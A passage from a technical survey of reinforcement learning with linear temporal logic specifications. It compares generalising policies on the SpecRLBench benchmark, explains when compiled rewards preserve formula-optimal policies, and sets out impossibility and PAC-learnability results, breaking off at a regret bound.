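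Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to formulas unlike those in training, but that can't fully explain them, because GCRL-LTL never trains on formulas and still loses 22 points in Zone. Longer tasks are harder for any method. A robot that completes each stage 95% of the time completes two stages in 90% of runs and five in only 77%. Longer tasks also take more time, and GCRL-LTL ran out of time in about a quarter of the new Zone tasks.

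Safety was a bigger problem on endless tasks. When the agent had to keep visiting several regions and never enter others, GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 56% of runs in Letter and 46% in Zone. DeepLTL did so in 37% and 34%, and GenZ-LTL in 3% and 4%. GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use a threshold to handle what the agent should avoid, and Guo and colleagues point out that the right threshold can vary from formula to formula.

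Success rates fell for all kinds of methods in harder environments, where the ant replaced the point robot, a camera replaced the distance sensors, or the zones moved. For tasks with several robots, Guo and colleagues used policies trained on a single robot and ignored collisions. GenZ-LTL completed 80% of tasks in which each robot had its own goals, but only 69% of those in which the robots had to be in the right regions at the same time. DeepLTL completed 63% and 51%, respectively.

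GenZ-LTL has the best results in this comparison, but there are two reasons to be careful with them. First, its developers ran the tests. In their 2025 paper, DeepLTL scored between 81% and 91% on four LetterWorld formulas taken from Jackermeier and Abate, who had reported at least 97% for it on every LetterWorld formula. Second, in the benchmark's Letter and Zone environments, an agent that has reached one region can usually still get to any other, so a short-sighted choice adds some steps but rarely makes the task fail. A building with one-way doors would be a harder test for GenZ-LTL, and SemLTL was designed for such cases.

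### Other methods from 2026

A February 2026 method from Jackermeier and colleagues keeps DeepLTL's lookahead but replaces lists of labels with short Boolean formulas. Suppose an agent can make progress in any state where a is true and c is false, whatever the values of b and d. DeepLTL lists four labels, {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, while the new method gives the policy a ∧ ¬c. A policy that has learned to achieve a and b separately should then be better able to achieve a ∧ b. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each later step, lets the policy adapt its current step to what follows. Jackermeier and colleagues report that their method significantly outperforms earlier ones on a wide range of tasks, but SpecRLBench doesn't include it.

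*SpecMAGIC* (October 2026) extends the idea of reusable subtasks to teams of agents. It breaks the formula into reach-and-avoid steps and learns one set of policies for them. Its success rates stay high on formulas that need longer sequences than those in training, and it can handle endless tasks. The main competing method, ACC-MARL, gives each agent an encoding of the automata that was pre-trained on a fixed distribution. It can't handle endless tasks and works only when each agent has its own task.

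All the methods in SpecRLBench assume a known labelling function. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) drops this assumption for policies that must handle many formulas. The agent then has to learn what the propositions mean as well as how to make them true.

### What the generality costs

Training one policy for all formulas takes a lot of experience. A grid world can simulate fifteen million steps quickly, but a physical robot that takes ten steps per second would need more than 17 days of continuous operation. This is worthwhile if the tasks change often, but a warehouse robot with a single permanent task would spend much of that time practising tasks it will never perform.

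The policy's performance also depends on what it was trained on. Jackermeier and Abate trained LTL2Action on complex formulas to improve its poor results on them, but it did worse. Adding propositions also makes learning harder. In versions of FlatWorld with 8 to 20 regions, the success rates of DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL generally fell as the number of regions grew. A policy that hasn't learned to reach one of the regions will fail on every formula that requires visiting it. According to Guo and colleagues, handling propositions that didn't exist in training, such as a new loading bay, remains an open problem.

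Finally, there is no guarantee of performance on any particular new formula. Qiu and colleagues make this objection to methods that train on sampled formulas, but their own method offers no such guarantee either, because its plans rely on learned estimates. Jackermeier and Abate prove a bound on how far a reward-maximising policy can fall short of the best possible one, but the bound applies to the average over a distribution of formulas, so a policy could average 99% success while always failing on one formula in 100.

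A failure on a new formula may also be hard to interpret. GenZ-LTL reports failure when it runs out of subgoals to try. The task may be impossible, or an earlier choice by the robot may have ruled out the solution.

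## Whether the best policy for the reward is the best policy for the formula

A standard algorithm trained on a compiled reward looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, but the user wants the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Compilation is only safe if these are the same policy. A compiler can easily guarantee this for tasks with a deadline, although many popular rewards don't. Ordinary discounted rewards cannot guarantee it for tasks without a deadline, and researchers have proposed several workarounds.

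### Tasks with a deadline

Jothimurugan and colleagues show in their tutorial that the 0-or-1 reward is exact for any task that must be finished within H steps. Their reward comes at step H even if the agent finishes earlier, which matters if the algorithm discounts. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the warehouse robot can take a careful route, which takes 200 steps and succeeds 95% of the time, or a shortcut, which takes 50 steps and succeeds 50% of the time. If the robot gets its 1 on arrival, the careful route has a value of 0.95 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 and the shortcut 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.30, so the less reliable route has the higher value. If the 1 always comes at step 200, discounting multiplies both success rates by the same factor, so the careful route has the higher value.

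Robustness values can mislead even without discounting. A policy's average value mixes how often it succeeds with by how much. Suppose one policy succeeds in 90% of runs with a value of 0.1 and fails in the rest with a value of −1. Another succeeds in only 50% of runs, but with a value of 1, and its failures are near misses with a value of −0.1. Their averages are

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.01

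0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.45.

A learner that maximises expected robustness will choose the policy that fails half the time. It can even prefer a policy that succeeds 1% of the time to one that succeeds 90% of the time. With robustness values between −1 and 1, the first can average close to 0.01 and the second close to −0.1.

In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, the policy with the highest value satisfies the formula if any policy can.

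In a random environment, a designer can reduce ranking errors by adding a bonus B to the reward for every successful run. If robustness stays between −1 and 1, a policy whose success rate is more than 2/B higher than another's will always have the higher average reward. With B = 5, the two policies above average 4.49 and 2.95, which ranks them correctly. But the designer has to choose B, and policies with closer success rates can still be ranked incorrectly.

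SPECTRL's shaped reward has the same weakness. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that it preserves the best policy only in deterministic environments. In random ones, it can favor a policy that succeeds less often, as an example using the quadcopter's score ranges shows. Suppose one policy finishes 60% of its runs with a reward of 0.5 and gets stuck at depth 0 in the rest, with a score of −70, for an average of −27.7. Another finishes 50% of its runs with the same reward, but its failures reach depth 2 and score −30, so it averages −14.75. The second policy scores higher because the partial credit for its failures outweighs its lower success rate. The unshaped reward couldn't distinguish the two policies, because both would average −∞.

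### Shaping that cancels out

The potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, which Camacho and colleagues applied to reward machines, avoids this problem in random environments as well. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards from a potential Φ add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is 0 in every state where a run can end, or if the run is endless and Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy gets this same amount, so the order of the policies doesn't change.

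SPECTRL's partial credit depends on where the run ended, and potential-based shaping has to remove that dependence. Switching to potentials would not have helped SPECTRL, because its learning algorithm, augmented random search, only compares the scores of whole runs, and potential-based shaping would add the same constant to all of them. Q-learning does benefit from potential-based shaping, since it updates its estimates after every step and can use the extra rewards before they cancel.

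Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, whether or not that policy is best for the formula. If taking the risky shortcut is optimal under the original reward, it is also optimal under the shaped reward.

### A slow but certain route

The four-state example, with the formula Eventually s₁ and a reward of 1 for every step in s₁, shows why tasks without a deadline are harder. Action a₁ is a gamble that succeeds half the time. Action a₂ is certain to succeed but slow, because the agent leaves the waiting state for s₁ with a probability of only ε per step. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the two discounted values as

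gamble: γ / (2(1 − γ))

slow route: εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)).

Cancelling the common factors, the slow route has the higher value if 2γε > 1 − γ + γε, or

ε > (1 − γ)/γ.

At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.0101. If ε = 0.001, the gamble is worth 49.5 and the slow route only about 8.9. The best policy for the reward therefore fails half the time, even though another policy never fails. The slow route takes about 1,000 steps on average, and a reward 1,000 steps away is worth almost nothing at this discount. Giving a single reward on arrival doesn't help, because it multiplies both values by 1 − γ and the gamble's value is still higher.

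Raising the discount factor helps if it is raised far enough. At γ = 0.999 the gamble still scores slightly higher than the slow route, 499.5 to 499.25. At γ = 0.9999 the slow route scores higher, about 9,090 to 5,000. Some discount factor is high enough for any given ε, but none works for every ε, because ε can be arbitrarily small. The designer has to choose γ before training, when nobody knows ε.

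### The impossibility theorem

Alur and colleagues prove that a better translation from formula to reward can't avoid this problem. A translation here is a computable function that takes the states S, the actions A, the initial state s₀, the labelling function L and the formula φ, and returns a reward machine and a discount factor. It isn't given the transition probabilities T, so its output can't depend on them. It preserves optimality if, for every possible T, every policy that maximizes the discounted reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying φ.

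By the theorem, there are a state set S, an action set A, an initial state s₀ and a labelling function L for which every translation of Eventually b into a reward machine and discount factor can fail. Whichever pair the translation returns, there are transition probabilities under which some policy is best for the reward but not for the formula. The translation can set only the reward and the discount factor, and it cannot change the environment.

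The proof uses the four-state environment with adjustable probabilities and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

1. Suppose a₁ always reaches s₁ and the waiting state has no exit. Only a₁ satisfies the formula, so a correct reward must give it a higher total than a₂, by some margin d.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most d/2.
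3. Give the waiting state an exit so unlikely that the agent will almost certainly still be there at step t. Action a₂ now satisfies the formula with probability 1, but most of a₁'s lead remains.
4. Let a₁ fail very occasionally. It still has the higher expected reward, but its satisfaction probability is now below 1.

Memory in the reward doesn't help, because it can only record what has already happened. An agent that never leaves the waiting state and one that leaves after step t have the same history for the first t steps, so any reward based on that history is the same for both. By the time their histories differ, discounting has made the difference in reward too small to matter. The theorem therefore covers every history-dependent reward, including those that no finite machine could compute. Alur and colleagues add that a similar proof works for safety formulas such as Always ¬o.

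Access to the formula's structure doesn't fix this either if the learner still maximises a discounted reward. QRM and CRM converge to the best discounted policy for their reward machine, so at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001 they would learn the gamble. DiRL's graph for Eventually s₁ has only one edge, and a discounting algorithm would make the same mistake on that edge. On longer tasks, DiRL's planner compares success rates without discounting them, so discounting distorts only the learning within subtasks.

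The theorem still allows the designer to add states to the environment, let the discount factor depend on T, change what the formula means, or stop discounting.

### Turning the task into reaching a sink

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) modifies the environment. Omega-regular objectives are those that a finite automaton on infinite runs can describe, including all of LTL. The method builds the product of the environment and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, then adds a sink state. Each time the run visits an accepting state, it moves to the sink with probability 1 − λ and otherwise continues. A simulator can do this by flipping a biased coin, without knowing T. The agent's new task is to reach the sink.

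If a run of the original product visits accepting states N times, it reaches the sink with probability 1 − λᴺ. A run with infinitely many visits satisfies the formula and reaches the sink with certainty. A run with only a few visits usually doesn't reach it if λ is close to 1.

When some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any λ between 0 and 1 works. That policy is certain to reach the sink, while any policy that sometimes stops visiting accepting states may miss it. In the four-state example, the slow route satisfies the formula with probability 1, so the best policy under this method takes it for every ε.

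The value of λ starts to matter when even the best policy can fail. Suppose the warehouse robot has to patrol forever. One policy gets onto a safe loop in 40% of runs and otherwise gets stuck before completing a single round. The other uses a worn ramp that has a 1% chance of collapsing after each round. The ramp will collapse sooner or later, so the second policy never satisfies the formula. With λ = 0.99, each round on the ramp has about the same chance of leading to the sink as to a collapse, so the ramp policy reaches the sink in 50% of runs and beats the safe-loop policy, which reaches it in 40%. With λ = 0.999, the ramp policy reaches the sink in only 9% of runs, and the safe-loop policy correctly ranks first. But if the chance of a collapse is 0.01% per round, the ramp policy reaches the sink in 91% of runs at this λ, so λ has to be higher still.

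Alur and colleagues point out that the required λ depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer can't calculate it in advance and in practice picks a large value. The learner still has to solve the reachability task. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues warn in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that Q-learning without a discount can get stuck on wrong values. If every estimate starts at 1 and the agent can go round in a loop, each state in the loop keeps its value of 1 because the next state has the same value. Adding an ordinary discount fixes this but brings back the preference for the gamble.

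### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues avoid the sink and use two discount factors, γ_B in accepting states and γ in all others:

| State | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| any other | 0 | γ |

Both factors approach 1 together, but γ has to do so much faster:

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

One choice that meets this condition is γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ). Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, as γ_B approaches 1, the expected return of every policy then approaches the policy's probability of satisfying the formula. A run with n accepting visits has a return of at most 1 − γ_Bⁿ, which shrinks to 0 in this limit. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often loses little to discounting between visits, so its return approaches 1.

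The rate at which this happens depends on how often the visits come. If a run starts in an accepting state and returns to one every k steps, its return is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B·γᵏ⁻¹). The correct value is 1 in every row below:

| γ | γ_B | Visit every 10 steps | Visit every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.99999999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

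In a finite environment, the best policy for the reward is also best for the formula when γ is above some threshold below 1, but this threshold again depends on T. In the four-state example, the threshold is 1/(1 + ε), the same as for the ordinary reward, because the agent waits in non-accepting states.

A designer also can't just set γ extremely close to 1, because learning then becomes slow and often unstable, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. The values of good and bad actions may also be too close together for a neural network to tell them apart.

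The two-discount reward is still in use. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) relies on the same limit theorem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* proves an optimality theorem for a more general version of the reward, but describes guarantees for continuous states and actions, which most robots have, as an open problem.

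### Discounting only the successes

The waiting problem disappears if steps without a reward aren't discounted. Hahn, Perez and colleagues took this approach in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* because a single reward at the sink is too sparse. They reward the agent at accepting states and apply a discount factor below 1 only there. Voloshin, Verma and Yue proposed a similar scheme, called eventual discounting, in 2023.

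If each accepting visit earns 1, a run with N visits has a return of

1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

Apart from the constant 1/(1 − γ), this is the chance of reaching the sink with λ = γ. The slow route in the four-state example is therefore optimal at any discount factor, but the worn ramp can still score higher than the safe loop. This resolves a disagreement in the literature. Jothimurugan and colleagues write that eventual discounting preserves optimal behaviour, whereas Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, say that it generally does so only with a suitable discount factor. Any discount factor is suitable for tasks that some policy can satisfy with probability 1, but for other tasks the choice generally matters, as Le and colleagues say.

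Eventual discounting also gives the agent no reward before its first accepting visit. *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (Shah, 2026) addresses this with cycle experience replay (CyclER), which rewards each completed run according to the accepting path through the automaton on which it earned the most. The agent can then earn credit for part of a cycle without reaching an accepting state.

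Shah tested CyclER in FlatWorld, where the agent had to keep visiting red, green and yellow regions, never enter blue ones, and collect an ordinary reward at the same time. CyclER consistently learned to repeat the cycle. The baseline used eventual discounting, which gives a reward with the right optimum, but the agent never found any of that reward and learned to collect only the ordinary one.

### Policies that are nearly the best

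Even with a suitable discount factor, a learner usually finds a policy that is only close to the best. Alur and colleagues prove that for safety formulas, no reduction to discounted rewards can guarantee that a policy with a nearly optimal reward also has a nearly optimal chance of satisfying the formula. Their result also covers reductions that modify the environment, as long as each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the original.

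Discounted rewards change gradually with the transition probabilities, while satisfaction probabilities can jump. Suppose a robot stands forever in a room where collisions are impossible. It satisfies Always ¬o, where o means a collision, with probability 1. If each step instead has a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision, the probability is 0, because a collision will eventually happen. The discounted reward is almost the same in both cases.

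### Discounting the formula instead

Another response is to put the discount into the specification. Alur, Bastani and four co-authors did this in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) by giving events in the near future more weight than distant ones. According to Jothimurugan and colleagues, such formulas translate directly into discounted rewards.

Suppose reaching s₁ at step k counts as γᵏ instead of 1. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the gamble is worth 0.495 and the slow route 0.089, so the gamble is the better policy. One can read this discount as a 1% chance at every step that the run ends. If the robot's battery or the building's opening hours impose such a risk, the discounted formula may describe the task better than the original. But if the user doesn't mind waiting, it describes a different task. The user also has to choose a number (γ) again, which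 plain LTL doesn't require.

### Averaging instead of discounting

The remaining option is the limit-average reward, the average reward per step over an endless run. Rewards from any finite number of initial steps don't affect this average. Alur and colleagues show that it is enough for Eventually b, using a reward machine that gives 0 until b happens and 1 at every step afterwards. The expected average equals the satisfaction probability, so in the four-state example it is 0.5 for the gamble and 1 for the slow route, whatever ε is. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives a reward machine for safety.

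Patrols are more difficult. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit to b and the formula is Always Eventually b. A policy that is certain to visit b once every 1,000 steps always satisfies the formula, but its average reward is only 0.001 per step. A policy that stays at b forever in half its runs and never reaches it in the other half averages 0.5, though it satisfies the formula only half the time. Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that takes only the labels as input works for this formula in all environments. They left open whether one could work if the translation may also use the environment's states and actions.

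Le and colleagues show that the best policy for the reward can also be the best policy for the formula. They first prove that the reward needs memory. Their example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. The car circles in the same place before and after the visit, and a single visit doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. A reward without memory therefore gives the same average to a car that never visits the station, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

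Their general construction looks for accepting end components. Each is a part of the product where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula by moving through all of it. An agent rewarded only for being in one could keep circling through states that aren't accepting. The machine therefore prescribes an action for each state so that an agent following the prescription keeps meeting the acceptance condition. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the prescription and 0 after it deviates.

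Which parts of the product are end components depends on which transitions are possible, and the translation doesn't know this. The machine handles it by keeping three things in its state:

- the current state of the automaton
- a flag that says whether the agent has deviated
- the set of all transitions seen so far.

Whenever the agent discovers a new transition, the machine clears the flag and recomputes the prescriptions. An agent that follows a mistaken prescription forever will almost surely encounter the transition that exposes the mistake.

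Le and colleagues prove that, under this reward, no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least the first policy's satisfaction probability. The two maximums are therefore equal, and a policy with the highest average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. Similarly, a policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability. This is consistent with the result about nearly optimal policies, because limit-average rewards can jump in the same way as satisfaction probabilities.

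The translation answers the 2021 question of whether LTL can be turned into limit-average reward machines without knowing T. It also seems to answer a second question, about reductions that may modify the environment, because the product construction turns any reward machine into an ordinary reward. It does not settle whether nearly optimal policies can carry over to discounted rewards when the number of real steps per modified step is unlimited.

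The machine can be very large, because the number of possible sets of transitions is exponential in the number of transitions. The four-state environment with a two-state automaton and two actions has up to 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 transitions to track, and so 2⁶⁴ possible sets, or about 18 quintillion. A program needs to create only the machine states that come up, but the learner can't share much experience between so many states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, the machine doesn't need to track the set and is about as small as the automaton.

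### Learning from average rewards

Maximising a limit average is also harder than maximising a discounted sum. Le and colleagues do it by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k they use a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an error tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. The discount factor still has to pass an unknown threshold, but it eventually does because the algorithm keeps raising it. This answers another of the 2021 questions by showing that an algorithm can learn all LTL tasks in the limit.

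In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) object that a series of discount factors gives little indication of when the optimal policy will appear, and that Le and colleagues didn't implement the method. They also describe the earlier result as convergence in value only. This understates it, since Le and colleagues prove that the policies themselves become optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues' own algorithm uses no rewards. It estimates the transition probabilities and computes the chance of reaching the goal directly, so it doesn't need to translate the formula into a reward.

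Kazemi and colleagues keep the average reward but restrict the tasks and environments. Their method handles absolute liveness formulas, which no finite beginning of a run can violate. "Keep visiting X and E" and the pendulum task Eventually Always up are both examples. In the basic version, the agent must be able to get from any state of the environment to any other. Even then, the product with an automaton may contain dead ends, states with no way back, so they designed a reward machine that preserves the connections. In their experiments, a version of Q-learning for average rewards reliably found optimal policies in a single uninterrupted run, including on tasks where these dead ends had made earlier methods fail. A patrol that must also avoid obstacles forever is outside this class, because one collision permanently violates the formula.

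## Whether either strategy can guarantee a good policy from finite experience

An algorithm without rewards, such as the one by Palasamudram and colleagues, avoids the translation problem. But on tasks without a deadline, no one can bound in advance how much experience a learner will need, whether or not it uses a reward.

### What a PAC guarantee promises

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, for example 0.05 and 0.1. As Yang and colleagues define it, an algorithm is PAC for a formula φ if the policy π it produces after N samples satisfies

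Pr[ J^φ(π) ≥ J* − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where J* is the highest satisfaction probability any policy can reach. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. As Jothimurugan and colleagues point out, this lets the agent know when to stop without knowing how the environment behaves.

Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards because rare events hardly affect a discounted sum. Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rewards after step 459 then add up to less than 1% of the maximum total. A transition with a probability of one in a million has less than a 0.05% chance of occurring by then, so a learner that never discovers it loses almost no expected reward. The learner only needs to estimate each transition probability to a fixed accuracy. About 18,400 samples will estimate any probability to within 0.01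 with 95% confidence, whether the true value is 0.5 or one in a million.

### Two environments that produce the same data

For the formula Eventually h, Yang and colleagues construct two environments in which a rare event decides everything. The agent starts in state g and has two actions:

| Action in g | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | reaches h with probability p | falls into a trap with probability p |
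| a₂ | falls into a trap with probability p | reaches h with probability p |

Otherwise the agent stays in g and can try again. Always choosing the right action therefore succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, while always choosing the wrong one never succeeds. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be within 0.1 of the best probability in both.

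Until the agent first leaves g, both environments produce the same data. The chance of seeing it leave within N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p equal to one in a million and N = 100,000, this is about 0.095. In the other 90.5% of cases the learner can only guess, so its overall chance of choosing correctly is at most about 55%. The general lower bound is

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p),

which is about 1.6 million samples for δ = 0.1. If p is one in a billion, it is 1.6 billion. Whatever N an algorithm fixes in advance, some value of p makes it too small.

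The ability to restart from any state doesn't help, because the argument also covers learners that can directly sample any action in any state, which is a stronger ability than DiRL requires.

### Only finitary formulas are learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds.

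The proof that no other formula is learnable relies on finding an "uncommittable" run, which repeats the same labels forever but whose verdict a later change could reverse at any time. A run that stays outside g forever is uncommittable for Eventually g, and a run without collisions is uncommittable for Always ¬o. A run that visits X again and again is uncommittable for Always Eventually X, because the visits could have stopped at any point.

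Every formula that isn't finitary has a run like this. Yang and colleagues prove it using the formula's automaton, which must contain a cycle that makes the formula true, a cycle that makes it false, and a path from one to the other. They label the two environments so that waiting in g repeats the run's pattern, and taking one exit makes the formula true while taking the other makes it false. Learning the formula in these environments is exactly as hard as learning Eventually h.

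The proof that finitary formulas are learnable compiles the formula into a reward over a fixed number of steps, then applies an existing PAC algorithm for such rewards. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a broader sufficient condition. Roughly, an objective is learnable if a program can compute a run's score to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part of the run. Discounted sums meet this condition, but Eventually g doesn't.

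Yang and colleagues also tested three existing algorithms, including the sink method of Hahn and colleagues and the two-discount reward of Bozkurt and colleagues. One test used the two environments above, with p varied from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples, N, from 10 to 100,000. It measured how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as N increased, but the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. Someone who doesn't know p therefore can't tell how many samples are needed. The tests didn't include a method like DiRL, but the theorem also applies to such methods.

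### Small changes that reverse the best policy

Alur and colleagues proved a similar result for safety formulas at about the same time. In their example, adapted slightly here, a robot can stay in one room or move permanently to another, and it must never collide with anything. One room has no risk of collision, and the other has a small risk x at each step. The robot doesn't know which room is which.

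In their definition, an algorithm outputs a new policy after every sample and guarantees that at most N of them will be bad. Suppose N = 1,000 and x is one in 20,000. With over 90% probability, the first 2,001 samples contain no collision, whichever room is the dangerous one. To meet its guarantee in both environments, the algorithm would have to output at least 1,001 good policies for each from the same data. That is impossible with 2,001 policies, because no policy is good for both.

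Yang and colleagues call this a weaker version of their theorem because it covers fewer formulas. But Alur and colleagues rule out every sample limit, while Yang and colleagues' definition requires a limit that is polynomial in its inputs. This difference matters little, because Yang and colleagues' lower bound grows to infinity as p shrinks, which also rules out every fixed N.

Both proofs work because specifications for endless tasks aren't robust. A specification is robust if an optimal policy stays close to optimal after any small enough change in the transition probabilities. Discounted rewards are robust in this sense, which is unrelated to quantitative semantics.

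Jothimurugan and colleagues show that Eventually does not. In a version of their door example, a robot has to get through either of two doors. It can wait at the first or move permanently to the second. If the first never opens and the second opens with a probability of one in a billion per step, the best policy is to wait at the second, which succeeds with probability 1. If both probabilities change by one in a billion, so that the first door sometimes opens and the second never does, the same policy never succeeds.

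Limit-average rewards aren't robust either, and no general PAC algorithm exists for them, so the translation by Le and colleagues doesn't get around the theorem.

### Why this favours neither strategy

The formula describes only the task, so it can't supply the fact about the environment that the learner lacks. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers any procedure that turns samples into a policy, including one that reads the formula, builds a model or splits the task into parts. DiRL's lower bound doesn't contradict this theorem, because it doesn't compare the policy with the best one.

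Extra knowledge about the environment can also help both strategies. Suppose the designer of the four-state example knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001. The gamble then either never fails or fails at least once in 1,000 attempts on average, and the slow route, if it works at all, takes about 1,000 steps on average. Any discount factor above about 0.999999 gives a reward whose best policy is also best for the formula. The designer could not calculate this threshold before training without the bound on probabilities.

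### What restores the guarantee

Researchers have found several kinds of knowledge that make endless tasks learnable. In the two-environment example with p equal to one in a million, they amount to the following:

| Kind of knowledge | What the learner would know |
|---|---|
| Minimum transition probability | No possible transition is rarer than one in a million |
| Topology | Which action can lead to h |
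| Recurrence time | 95% of runs settle within about 3 million steps |
| Expected conditional distance | The best policy needs 1 million steps on average |

If the learner knows a minimum probability for every possible transition, it can infer from enough tries that a transition it has never seen is probably impossible. With a minimum of 0.01, an agent that tries an action 299 times without leaving a room can be 95% sure that the action never leads out. With a minimum of one in a million, it needs about 3 million tries. Such a minimum is easy to obtain for a simulator that uses simple dice rolls, but hard to justify for a physical robot, because its rarest failures may never have been observed.

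Knowing the topology means knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In the two-environment example, this is enough to tell the actions apart without any samples, but it isn't always enough. Suppose both actions can lead to either h or the trap. One reaches h with probability 0.9p and the trap with probability 0.1p, and the other has these probabilities reversed. The topology then no longer distinguishes the actions, and the learner again has to wait for a rare event.

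This may explain why later papers describe Fu and Topcu's 2014 PAC algorithm differently. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) states that it requires knowing the topology. Yang and colleagues write that its guarantee depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. An algorithm that relies on the topology also needs a time limit of this kind to bound the number of samples it uses.

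Perez and colleagues' own algorithm doesn't need the topology, but it does need the recurrence time, which is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state at least twice in some region it can never leave. Those T steps are then enough to determine what the run will keep doing forever. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all memoryless policies.

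The algorithm optimistically assumes that any action it has tried fewer than k times in a state leads to certain success. It then computes the best policy, runs it for T steps and updates its estimates. This optimism leads the agent towards the actions it has tried least. The algorithm stops when it has tried every action k times in all the states its policy can reach within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the other inputs.

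Perez and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product MDP had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives a k of about 71 million, or up to 3.4 billion recorded transitions. The run took about 40 minutes, and the result guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. Every policy they observed was optimal, so the guarantee requires far more data than learning the task does.

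A user who doesn't know T can calculate an upper bound from the minimum transition probability, but the bound is exponential in the number of states. For this grid, where the minimum is 0.2, it is about 22 billion steps instead of 19.

*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) uses the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps a policy takes to reach the goal, with runs that never reach it counted as 0. If this average is at most ℓ, the chance that a run reaches the goal only after step H is at most ℓ/H. The learner can therefore cut runs off at a large enough H and miss few that would have reached the goal later.

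Svoboda and colleagues argue that this assumes nothing about the environment, because the user can choose ℓ as a limit. The algorithm then guarantees a policy close to the best among those that respect the limit, but the best policy overall may not be one of them. If the slow route in the four-state example takes 1,001 steps on average and the user sets ℓ = 100, the agent does best by taking the slow route about 10% of the time and gambling otherwise. It then succeeds in about 55% of runs, although another policy always succeeds.

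They also prove that the number of samples has to grow with the distance, which can be huge even in a simple environment. In a chain of 30 states where each step forward succeeds half the time and otherwise sends the agent back to the start, the expected distance is at least 2²⁹, or about 537 million steps.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends this approach to games in which one player tries to reach a goal and the other tries to prevent it. Each player can learn a near-optimal strategy with its own algorithm and without seeing the other's states. The number of samples is polynomial in the expected conditional distance and the other inputs. However, the players have to cooperate during training, because an opponent who always makes the same bad move could keep the first player from ever seeing the rest of the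 game.

### Regret bounds and guarantees in the limit

Instead of a PAC guarantee, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, bound the regret, the total shortfall over K training episodes:

R(K) = (J* − J₁) + (J* − J₂) + … + (J* − J_K),

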